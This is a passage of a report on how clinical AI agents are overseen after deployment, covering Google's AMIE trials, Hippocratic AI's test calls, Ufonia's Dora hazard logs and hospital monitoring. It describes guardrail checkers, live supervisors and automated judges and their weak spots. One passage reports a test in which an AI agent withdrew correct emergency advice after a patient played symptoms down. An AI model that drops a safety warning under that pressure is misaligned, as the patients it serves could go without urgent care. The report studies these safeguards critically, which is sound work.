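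The grading scale can change too. On July 22, 2025, as the silent run was ending, the National Cancer Institute published version 6.0 of the CTCAE. According to the institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*, the new version addresses how immunotherapy side effects are described, among other problems, and the institute has matched every old term and grade to it. A hospital that adopts version 6.0 would have to update the agent's instructions and relabel its test notes. None of the four checks would reveal a failure to do so, because the agent's grades would still match the old labels.

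### Monitoring abilities instead of tools

A hospital with a hundred AI tools would struggle to run all these checks on each one. *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, by Kellogg and others from the same group, proposes monitoring the abilities that tools share. An older prediction model learns one task from one group of patients, so it makes sense to monitor it alone. But many language-model tools may rely on the same underlying model, so a weakness in it can affect them all.

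Kellogg and colleagues list ten such abilities, including summarising, extracting information, translating, clinical reasoning and refusing unsafe requests. A hospital would record which abilities each tool uses and combine the warning signs from tools that share an ability. Automated checks, often by a second language model, would screen many outputs, and people would review the flagged ones.

The main example is a hypothetical hospital with three tools that write summaries: one for hospital stays, one for clinic visits and one for patients going home. Each tool normally has two reported omissions a month, but one month each has four. For any one tool, chance would produce four or more about one month in seven, so nobody investigates. Together the tools have twelve omissions instead of the usual six, and chance would produce twelve or more only about one month in fifty. Staff investigate,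 find that all twelve came from very long records, and shorten the input to all three tools.

When one tool has a fault, staff can also check the others for it before they show any sign of the problem. For example, if the tool for hospital stays drops allergies from long records, staff can immediately run long test records through the other two. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs for every tool, which would make this check quick.

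There is no direct evidence yet that the approach works. The example is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues did not collect or analyse any data. Results from the side-effect agent are mixed. The team wrote the agent's instructions using only notes about lung inflammation, yet the agent detected the other five conditions about as well, which suggests a shared ability. But its grading scores for current side effects ranged from 0.51 for colitis to 0.73 for skin inflammation, even though the model and steps were the same. A hospital that tracked only the average would miss the problem with colitis. At Stanford, too, far more of the early summaries were usable for one task than for another.

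Omissions are also a poor example because, as the tests on visit notes showed, a second model is much worse at detecting omissions than invented content. If people review only the outputs that a model flags, they might never count the twelve omissions, so a hospital would need to review some unflagged outputs as well. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the automated checks need regular human calibration, that one fix may not suit every tool, and that the riskiest tools still need their own monitoring. A hospital with good error logs could test the idea by checking whether combining past reports would have revealed known faults sooner, without more false alarms.

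### What hospitals do after launch

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, writes that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. This suggests that hospitals do very little oversight, but the figure is poorly supported. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check which systems it covered or what it counted as a formal mechanism. Studies may also fail to report oversight that exists. The evidence doesn't fully support the article's headline, and the figure isn't a sound basis for estimating how common oversight is.

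*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looks back at what was ready when two AI systems went into use in Britain's National Health Service. Neither was a language-model agent. Data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, while staff preparation, local testing, and plans for monitoring or stopping the systems were less so. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't test whether different assessors would have given the same scores. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a hospital can't lawfully share patient data without the right paperwork but can often launch a tool without deciding what would lead it to stop using it.

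Some teams continue to check their systems. Stanford estimates errors in ChatEHR's summaries, and Penda tracked the warnings that clinicians left unresolved. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another agent inside the patient record. Its team combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous system. The paper presents this as evidence that such monitoring is feasible, though working examples "remain rare".

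## Diagnostic conversations under physician supervision: Google's AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, questions the patient in a text chat and works out what might be wrong. Unlike the agent at Mass General Brigham, which reads notes that clinicians have already written, AMIE can make a mistake that reaches the patient during the conversation, before any clinician has seen it. Google has tried two safeguards. In one, AMIE withholds its diagnosis until a physician has approved it. In the other, a physician watches the whole chat and can stop it.

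AMIE's first test used actors who played patients from a script, much as medical school exams do. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, AMIE and primary care physicians held text consultations on 159 scripted cases, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE was free to discuss diagnoses with the actors, but in real care a licensed professional has to take responsibility for that advice.

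### Taking a history without giving advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built called "guardrailed AMIE", or g-AMIE. It is allowed to ask patients questions but not to give them individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or any recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, test or referral.

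Suppose a woman has had pain in her upper right abdomen for two weeks. g-AMIE first asks about the pain and her past illnesses, medications and family history, updating a summary after each answer. Once it can list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart, such as whether she has had a fever. Finally, it shows her a summary that she can correct, takes her questions and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

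A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If she asks whether the pain could be cancer and the draft reply offers an opinion, this agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts so that she doesn't wait too long. Vedadi and colleagues added the check because a model trained to be helpful may give a worried patient the opinion she asks for. The checker is itself a language model, so it is less dependable than a fixed control such as the access token in Brussels. Taken literally, the rule against offering opinions also forbids telling a man with crushing chest pain to go to hospital at once, so a clinic would need a separate rule for emergencies.

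A third agent writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews the transcript, note and message side by side in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

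The physician may review the advice hours after the chat, but this is still prior review because no advice reaches the patient until the physician approves it. The advice is therefore at level A2. The questions, however, reach the patient without a clinician seeing them first.

### The simulated-patient study

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle alone, and the rest did not. An actor played each scenario once each with g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The clinicians were 20 early-career physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. They worked under the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message.

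Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done each interview. Nineteen other physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. The actors also rated the conversations, and a language model compared the diagnoses with the correct diagnosis for each scenario.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
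|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more "red flags", the ten warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario. It covered 64% of them, while the human groups covered 40% and 52%. Even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, and nobody has established how many a safe interview must cover. A hospital that wanted to use this measure as a release gate would first have to settle that question.

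The result for adherence is also less certain than it looks, because only one person rated each interview. Three people who labelled an earlier set of AMIE's conversations agreed on only 80% of the turns. Raters found possible advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews but never considered it definite. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A physician in the comparison group broke the rule more clearly by telling a pregnant patient that he would order blood tests to adjust her epilepsy drug.

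### What the physician's review added

The study kept both the drafts and the edited versions, so readers can judge the reviewers separately from the system. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits were more useful for the human groups' work, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' scenarios and ten of the others'.

Reviewers sent 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages (93%) to the patient. The independent raters thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only 30 cases. In 26 others they thought the message needed different editing, and in four that there was too little information to send one. A clinic that took the 93% approval rate as evidence of safety would therefore be badly misled. The problem wasn't limited to AI, since the reviewers' decisions were even worse for the human groups' cases.

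Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. Edits have more room to worsen a good draft than to improve it. The reviewers had no training in the task, and some edited with billing or later care in mind, while the raters focused on the diagnosis. Reviewers also complained in later interviews that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case.

Some useful edits, such as advice on when to seek urgent care, may not have affected the scores. The research team also reports that reviewers consistently corrected invented facts, which is more encouraging than the result of the experiment with planted errors in patient messages. However, this finding is based on a qualitative reading of the edits, and the team did not plant errors in the notes to measure how many the reviewers missed.

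Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from the earlier AMIE study. Typing to a patient is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be much smaller. Reviewers found the work demanding, and they spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

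### The comparison groups' lack of practice

None of the human clinicians had trained for text consultations or for taking a history without discussing its meaning, whereas a language model can follow an unfamiliar instruction without practice. Physicians in particular learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and they usually share it with the patient, so the ban on discussing its meaning may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation.

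The gaps in the table would therefore probably be smaller after a few weeks of training, and they can't show that g-AMIE takes better histories than clinicians working in their usual way. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The results for g-AMIE alone are more useful to a hospital because they don't depend on how well the comparison groups did. But the patients were actors following scripts, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study and employed its authors.

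### Real patients with a physician watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes AMIE's first use in a clinic, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had booked urgent appointments for new problems that weren't emergencies. They chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and research staff emailed each transcript to the doctor the patient was due to see.

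This version did not follow g-AMIE's rule. At the end of the chat it gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, and no physician approved the list first. Safety during the chat depended on a live supervisor. One of seven physicians watched each patient's screen over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off, and had to stop the chat if any of these four things happened:

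- The supervisor saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor thought that something in the conversation could lead to clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study. Of the patients staff approached, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 signed the consent form and started a session, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. Staff excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. The screening relied on the reason given at booking and missed one patient who wanted to discuss a matter related to pregnancy and another who wanted to discuss mental health. A service with no live supervisor would need another way to notice such cases during the chat.

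The study paused after its first ten patients while hospital staff read every transcript to check that the supervision was working. It then resumed without changes.

No supervisor stopped a chat. According to the first published version of the study, supervisors spoke to patients three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced in October that the peer-reviewed version had been published in *The Lancet*. Reports of that version give a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions five chats in which someone added clinical information and one with a hallucination. Live Well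 News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

These interventions are a better measure of how often AMIE needed help than the absence of stops, because a supervisor who can fix a problem with one sentence has little reason to end the conversation. If supervisors had to add something in 3% to 6% of chats, a clinic running 10,000 chats a year without supervisors could expect 300 to 600 in which the patient did not get that help, at least until a physician read the transcript.

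The stopping criteria also missed a milder kind of harm. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Under g-AMIE's rule, the patient would have heard about cancer only if a physician had decided to mention it.

### Diagnostic accuracy in the clinic

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's answers read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 56% of the 98 cases, among its first three suggestions in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%.

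These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. The patient's own doctor could read AMIE's list before the visit, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. If the doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion for a cough that then cleared up, the suggestion would count as correct even if it was wrong. Accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis. Two of the three physicians who chose the final diagnoses also judged whether AMIE's answers matched them.

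Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the patient's record, a physical examination and often AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. With 98 patients, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the plans were equally safe. The blinding was also imperfect, since raters who guessed the source were right about 70% of the time.

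In a secondary result, AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, but higher confidence did not mean it was more likely to be right. A clinic therefore couldn't safely have AMIE escalate only its uncertain cases to a physician.

The study has other limits. It covered one clinic, had no comparison group and enrolled relatively few older patients, partly because screen-sharing required a laptop or desktop computer. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed. None of them needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Halfway through, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow, which left only about 50 patients for each model. Alphabet funded this study too. The president of Britain's Royal College of GPs told Hits Radio that the study can't show how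 safe the chats would be without such close supervision, and the researchers say that the evidence doesn't yet support autonomous use.

### Simulation, live supervision and delayed approval as release gates

Each of these arrangements exposes patients to more risk than the one before. When the patient is an actor, a mistake harms nobody. A physician supervising live can correct a mistake within seconds. With delayed approval, the physician can still correct a wrong diagnosis before the patient receives it, but can't undo the hours of delay if the system missed an emergency. It therefore makes sense to require the system to pass each step before moving to the next.

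The gate requires more conversations to rule out rarer failures. The last column of the table gives illustrative targets, calculated with the rule of three from the first section.

| Step | Published so far | Result that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 60 scenarios with g-AMIE | No missed emergency in 300 simulated emergencies, which rules out a miss rate above about 1% |
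| Live supervision | 100 completed chats | No dangerous error in 3,000 chats, which rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 |
| Delayed approval | No results with real patients | No serious harm in 30,000 chats, which rules out a rate above about 1 in 10,000 |

By the same rule, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, or about 6% for each of the two models taken separately. The study was big enough for its purpose, which was to show that the arrangement works in a clinic, but far too small to rule out rare harm.

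Simulation is the most efficient way to learn about rare emergencies, because every scenario can contain one. If one real patient in 200 has an emergency and AMIE misses fewer than 1% of them, it will miss fewer than one emergency per 20,000 patients. Showing this with ordinary patients would take about 60,000 chats. But this estimate holds only if real patients describe their symptoms as actors do, and a simulation can't reveal a danger that nobody wrote into a scenario.

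Live supervision can reveal such dangers, but it takes a lot of physicians' time. If each chat lasts half an hour, supervising 3,000 of them would take 1,500 hours. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise between live and delayed review. At the telehealth company Alan, physicians must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and they can edit replies or take over the conversation.

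Testing delayed approval takes the most patients and the best follow-up, because nobody is watching when the harm occurs. If researchers hear about only half of the serious harms, they need 60,000 chats to draw the conclusion in the table. A comparison with ordinary care is harder still, because a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Google can recruit on something like this scale. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a study in which 13,917 people discussed their symptoms with one of five experimental agents, about 2,800 per agent.

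g-AMIE ran on an older Gemini model than the Boston version and followed a different rule about advice, so the simulation tells us little about how the Boston version would behave, and neither study tested delayed approval with real patients. Google did go back to actors when it gave AMIE new tasks. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested treatment over several visits, and Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, reports a simulated study of video consultations.

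Google appears not to have published any thresholds that AMIE must meet to move from one step of testing to the next. It announced a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, before the Boston results were complete. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* cites "strong indications of safety" from the unfinished Boston study. Google had launched the new study by June 2026, four months before the Boston results appeared in *The Lancet*. The new study should provide the comparison that the Boston study lacked. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that this comparison is needed to measure AMIE's benefit over ordinary care.

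## Agents that telephone patients: test calls and safety cases

In Boston, a physician watched every chat between AMIE and a patient, but usually nobody else is on the line when a patient gets a call from an agent built by the American company Hippocratic AI, or from Dora, which the Oxford company Ufonia built to call patients after cataract surgery. Both agents ask about symptoms and give advice that no clinician has approved for that patient. Their conversations therefore fall at level A3, and neither company can withdraw a wrong answer after the patient has heard it.

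The two companies check the safety of their agents differently. Hippocratic AI has thousands of clinicians pose as patients, counts the agent's errors and grades them by the harm they could do. Ufonia lists the ways a call could harm someone and collects evidence that it has controlled each one, as the rules of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) require. A large test can show how often an agent makes errors, but not what would stop a particular error from hurting a patient. A safety case should explain that, though its evidence may come from small samples.

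### Hippocratic AI's test calls

Hippocratic AI's system, Polaris, has one language model that talks to the patient and more than 30 others that check matters such as doses, test results and whether to bring in a nurse. The agents educate patients, follow up after treatment and handle administrative tasks such as booking appointments, but they don't diagnose.

In Hippocratic AI's test calls, a licensed nurse or physician plays a patient and flags anything that sounds unsafe. Nurses on the company's staff then decide whether the concern is valid and how serious it is, and physicians settle the hard cases. *Polaris* (2024), the company's first paper on the system, announced large-scale testing as a third phase, after two phases with nurses and physicians. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reported in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*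 that 6,234 clinicians, 96% of them nurses, had evaluated 307,038 calls. The number of test calls has since passed 775,000, according to the company's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*.

Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), who also work for the company, report the error rates by version in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*.

| Grade of advice | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
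|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Risk of minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
| Risk of severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Risk of death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The improvement is believable, because the company used the errors that testers found to correct the next version. The exact figures are harder to trust, because the published accounts differ. Bhimani gave Polaris 1.0 a rate of 96.79% for correct advice, not 93.23%. Between the first two versions, the risk of severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% in the earlier account but fell from 0.32% to 0.10% in the later one. The company may have regraded old calls, but readers can't tell whether it did.

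The figure for Polaris 4.0 may not be comparable with the others either. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as a rate across all connected calls, which suggests the calls were to real patients. Patients can't be expected to flag a wrong dose as a nurse would. But the company's website gives identical rates for Polaris 6.0, next to its total of test calls.

The column for human clinicians needs the most caution. The paper says little about how many human calls the company assessed, or whether the clinicians had the same patient information and preparation as the agent. It says only that the tasks were equivalent and that licensed nurses and physicians did the assessing. These details matter because hospitals would have good reason to prefer the agent if nurses really gave wrong advice in almost a fifth of such calls.

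A reported rate of 0.00% also leaves room for serious errors. Mukherjee and colleagues report 99.58% correct advice for the last version in the test programme, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points either way, which implies a sample of roughly 60,000 calls. By the rule of three, finding no severe error in 60,000 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 20,000. WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, had nearly 2 million conversations through its Hippocratic AI agent in 13 months. At that upper limit, about 100 of them would have contained advice that could cause severe harm. No hospital could have established even this limit alone, and the result is far stronger than any test of AMIE has produced, though it still depends on the testers noticing the errors.

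### Why testers are not patients

The company's reviewers examine the calls that testers flag, so wrong advice that a tester doesn't notice apparently counts as correct. In the experiment with drafted messages, physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors. Hippocratic AI could plant errors in some test calls to measure how often testers miss them, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

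Nurses playing patients are also unusually easy for an agent to handle. They can pronounce "metoprolol", they know which symptoms matter, and they have no reason to hide that they stopped taking their tablets. A real patient may answer "yes" from across the room with the television on. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning errors start as speech recognition errors. They cite a study in which a leading commercial speech recogniser had a word error rate of 86% on patients' utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. Their own recogniser, adapted to medical speech, still had an error rate of 7.3% on medical terms.

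Mukherjee and colleagues accept that scripted tests miss some failures and say that live calls are the main way to find them. Language models score every live call on qualities such as tone and adherence to policy, and staff review transcripts and incident reports. The most informative check was an audit of the forms that the agent fills in during calls. In late 2025, people rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls and found at least one mistake in about one in 200 of those calls. This audit didn't rely on anyone to raise a concern first. A similar audit of medical advice would be more useful than another 100,000 test calls.

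A staged release follows testing. PSQH's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See* reports that at WellSpan, a nurse listened in on the agent's first 100 calls, then nurses reviewed each of the next 1,000 within a few hours. Even if none of those 1,100 calls had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 1 in 370. The stages are better suited to finding practical problems, such as a script that confuses patients or a transfer that fails. Bhimani wrote in 2025 that more than 95% of the company's patient calls ran on "auto-pilot".

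Hippocratic AI also claims "zero" incidents of harm in more than 323 million patient interactions. That count can cover only the incidents the company knows about. A patient who takes the wrong dose after a call may never connect the mistake to the call, and her hospital may never hear of it.

### Hazard logs and the two NHS standards

In England, the maker of a health IT system must follow a safety standard called DCB0129, and the organisation using the system must follow another, DCB0160. The maker has to manage the product's clinical risks, document how it does so and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who approves the safety documents. If the software sometimes skips questions, it takes a clinician to judge which omissions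 could lead to a patient losing their sight.

The central document is the hazard log, a table of the ways the product could harm a patient. Each entry gives the possible causes, the harm, the controls that should prevent it and the evidence that they work. The maker scores the severity and likelihood of each hazard before and after the controls, then uses these entries in the safety case to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppliers that want NHS England's authority to release a product must submit the log, the safety case report and a risk management plan, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets out.

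Under DCB0160, the hospital checks that the maker has complied and then makes its own risk assessment. This division is sensible because some hazards exist only in the hospital. Ufonia can show that Dora flags a painful eye, but only the hospital knows whether anyone will be free to call the patient back. Because Dora is a medical device, it must also satisfy Britain's device regulator.

Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that the standards were last substantially updated in 2018 and assume that software behaves consistently. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because of AI, and its consultation closed in September 2026. A hazard log can include "invents medical advice" like any other hazard, but gathering the evidence is harder because a language model needs many test runs, all of which must be repeated when the model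 changes.

### One missed symptom, from cause to evidence

Three weeks after a cataract operation, a woman tells Dora that her eye is comfortable and her sight is good, then asks whether it's normal for bright light to bother her. It usually is, but sensitivity to light can also be a sign of inflammation or of a piece of the old lens left inside the eye. If she has either problem and the agent only reassures her, she may get treatment too late.

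Ufonia worked with safety engineers at the University of York to find hazards like this. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist used a set of keywords to think through how each thing the agent should do might go wrong. They identified 40 hazardous scenarios.

The first control is in the agent's instructions. A Ufonia engineer explained in AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026) that the company uses software to test and rewrite them automatically, with a scoring system that can penalise a missed warning symptom more heavily than an unnecessary question. Each version must then pass a simulated test, in which one language model plays patients and another, the judge, checks the conversations for the listed hazards. If the judge finds a failure, the team corrects the data and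 tries again. A version that passes goes on to user testing, then to real patients with clinicians involved throughout, and finally to monitored use.

The gate's reliability depends on the judge's accuracy. Lim and colleagues tested several models as judges on 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which contained a hazard inserted by another model. The best judge detected 99.9% of the hazardous conversations, while ten clinicians, who each read 24 conversations, detected 95%. The judge detected hazards much more reliably than the automated checkers of visit notes detected omissions, probably because the judge is given the expected behaviour. Inserted hazards may also be more obvious than natural ones. Both the judge and the clinicians wrongly flagged 16% of the safe conversations. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 simulated calls contained a hazard, the judge would find nearly all 100 and raise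 almost 1,600 false alarms.

Real patients also interrupt the agent. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, examined 35 of Dora's real calls and found that in 20 of them the patient and the agent talked over each other during a part that mattered for safety. They then simulated interruptions with four commonly used language models, but did not test Dora itself. When a patient asked about sensitivity to light and changed the subject halfway through the answer, every model failed to give the rest of the required advice in all 30 trials. Without the interruption, three of the models never failed and the fourth failed four times. Only three of the 27 overlaps in the real calls were interruptions this abrupt. A model that reasons for longer before it speaks might finish the advice, but the patient would have to wait in silence for each reply.

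The table shows an illustrative hazard-log entry assembled from this published work and the hospital evaluation described below. The entry is not from Ufonia's own log.

| Cause of the missed symptom | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't follow up what the patient said | Instructions that penalise misses, and simulated calls before release | The judge detected 99.9% of hazardous test conversations |
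| The patient interrupts a question or the safety advice | Simulated interruptions before release | All four models tested dropped advice, so the hazard remains open unless Ufonia can show that Dora does better |
| A human reviewer cancels a correct warning | Automated checks alongside the reviewer, and better training | One known case, and no published test of the remedy |
| The symptom starts after the call | Advice on when to contact the hospital | Two patients with new problems returned promptly |

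Laying the evidence out like this shows where there is little of it, which an overall accuracy rate would not show. Ufonia says it links every call, test set, version of the instructions and verdict to the relevant hazard. When the company changes the model, it can therefore see which evidence it has to collect again.

### Dora's agreement with clinicians

The best test of Dora's judgement compared an early version with eye specialists. According to JoVE, the study recruited 225 patients, and an ophthalmologist supervised each call as it happened. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) reports that Dora identified 94% of the patients who the ophthalmologist thought needed further attention and cleared 86% of the others. Allowing for chance, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The ophthalmologist judged patients from the same telephone call, so the study couldn't reveal problems that only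 an eye examination would find.

A later version of Dora went into routine use at two NHS hospital trusts in 2022. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, published by Higham, Sideri and colleagues in April 2026, reports on 1,580 eligible patients, of whom 1,213 completed a call. Dora found no concerns in 767 of them, and all but four of these (99.5%) went the next two weeks without an unexpected change in their care.

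That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because few patients needed clinical intervention. Only 75 of the 446 with potential concerns did, or about 6.5% of all those who completed a call, so an agent that cleared everyone would have been right about 93.5% of the time. Another 12 of the cleared patients needed a change of treatment over the following months. Many of the later problems were swellings of the retina, which tend to appear after the three-week call, and Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks. The researchers would also have missed any patient who sought help at another hospital. Nine of the 16 authors worked for Ufonia, directed it or held options on its shares.

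One of the four patients had a piece of lens left in the eye. The patient had told Dora that the eye was white and painless and had asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call correctly. The error came from human review, which is usually the control for an agent's mistakes. A reviewer at Ufonia, who checked a sample of calls before the results went to the hospital, changed the label to "no concerns". A clinician at the hospital read a summary of every call before deciding what to do, but this patient's summary now carried the wrong label. The patient soon noticed new symptoms and went to the hospital.

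All of these results predate Dora's use of large language models. The older software used machine learning to match what patients said to a fixed list of meanings, then followed a prepared path through the conversation. Dora now combines language models with fixed controls, according to AI Engineer's *Ufonia*. The new version can probably interpret more of what patients say, but it can also fail in new ways, such as by inventing advice. The figures of 94% and 99.5% therefore aren't evidence for the new version. Ufonia reports about 200,000 calls at 20 British hospitals and contracts to reach a million patients, which should provide more than enough data for a new comparison with clinicians.

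### Colonoscopy calls at UC San Diego

UC San Diego Health, a university hospital system in California, uses a voice agent to telephone patients before a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the stomach. The agent explains the appointment, preparation steps and medication guidance using the patient's Epic record. Staff can review the outcome of each call, and nurses call patients who need more specific help. UC San Diego Health's *First-of-Its-Kind AI Voice Tool Redefines GI Procedure Prep*, published in April 2026, reports that the share of patients who missed or cancelled their appointments fell quickly in a pilot, but gives no numbers.

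Healthmonix, a company that sells health analytics, reported these numbers in a blog post about a conference talk by the hospital's chief health AI officer. The agent began calling patients in December 2025 and had made more than 4,000 calls by May. The rate of missed appointments fell from 10–15% to about 6%. Before the launch, the hospital made more than 500 test calls, analysed how the calls might fail and had nurses try to make the agent give unsafe answers.

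This looks like proportionate preparation for a hospital, and it uses elements of both other approaches. Neither account reports how the 500 test calls went, how often the live agent gave wrong instructions or how many patients it passed to a nurse. Even if all the test calls had gone well, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 0.6%, or 24 in 4,000 calls. A mistake about laxatives may only waste an appointment, but a patient who wrongly stops a blood thinner could have a stroke. The fall in missed appointments doesn't show that the advice was right. There was also no comparison group, and some of the fall may be due to patients simply getting a reminder, since nurses had often struggled to reach them during the day.

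Patients hear the instructions before any nurse checks the call, so the nurses are reviewing calls after the fact, although the hospital's data scientist describes the arrangement as "human-in-the-loop".

### Escalation and the busy line

During a call, a Hippocratic AI agent can escalate by transferring the patient to a person immediately or by marking the call for review within 24 hours. One of the background models monitors the call for reasons to escalate and can have the agent ask follow-up questions first, since "my chest feels tight" might mean a heart attack or a cold. The software that makes the transfer also checks that it went through.

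Between June and August 2025, the share of connected calls that the agents escalated fell from 3.4% to 0.77%, and immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as a reduction in needless escalation. They report an error rate of 0.07% for escalation decisions and no harm from any of the errors. But if that rate is a share of calls, and every error was a missed escalation, the agents missed about one in 12 of the patients they should have escalated. Dora, by contrast, flagged 37% of completed calls, and five out of six of those patients needed no intervention.

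Patients can also talk an agent out of escalating. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots with simulated patients, describes an agent that correctly told a patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played the symptom down without adding any new facts. Patients play down symptoms to nurses too, but a nurse is more likely to hear that the caller is short of breath. A simple safeguard would be to let only a clinician cancel an escalation.

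Someone has to answer the calls that an agent transfers. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls an hour, transfers 0.26% of them, and each transfer occupies a nurse for 20 minutes. If the transfers arrive at random, a lone nurse will already be busy for nearly half of them. With three nurses, all three will be busy for only about one transfer in 20. At the June rate of 1.22%, all three would be busy almost half the time. A hospital short of nurses therefore has a reason to want fewer escalations, even if that means losing some that patients need.

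None of these deployments seems to have published a rule for what the agent does when a transfer fails. In a clear emergency, it can tell the patient to call an ambulance, which doesn't depend on a free nurse. For less urgent problems, the NHS hospitals that used Dora called patients back within 48 hours. That would be too slow for an infection inside the eye, which can destroy sight within a day or two, so those patients had to follow the standing advice to ring the eye emergency department themselves. When the agent places the calls, the hospital can set it to stop dialling new patients until a nurse is free, which isn't possible with calls coming in to a clinic's switchboard.

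## Renewing prescriptions in Utah: the Doctronic pilot

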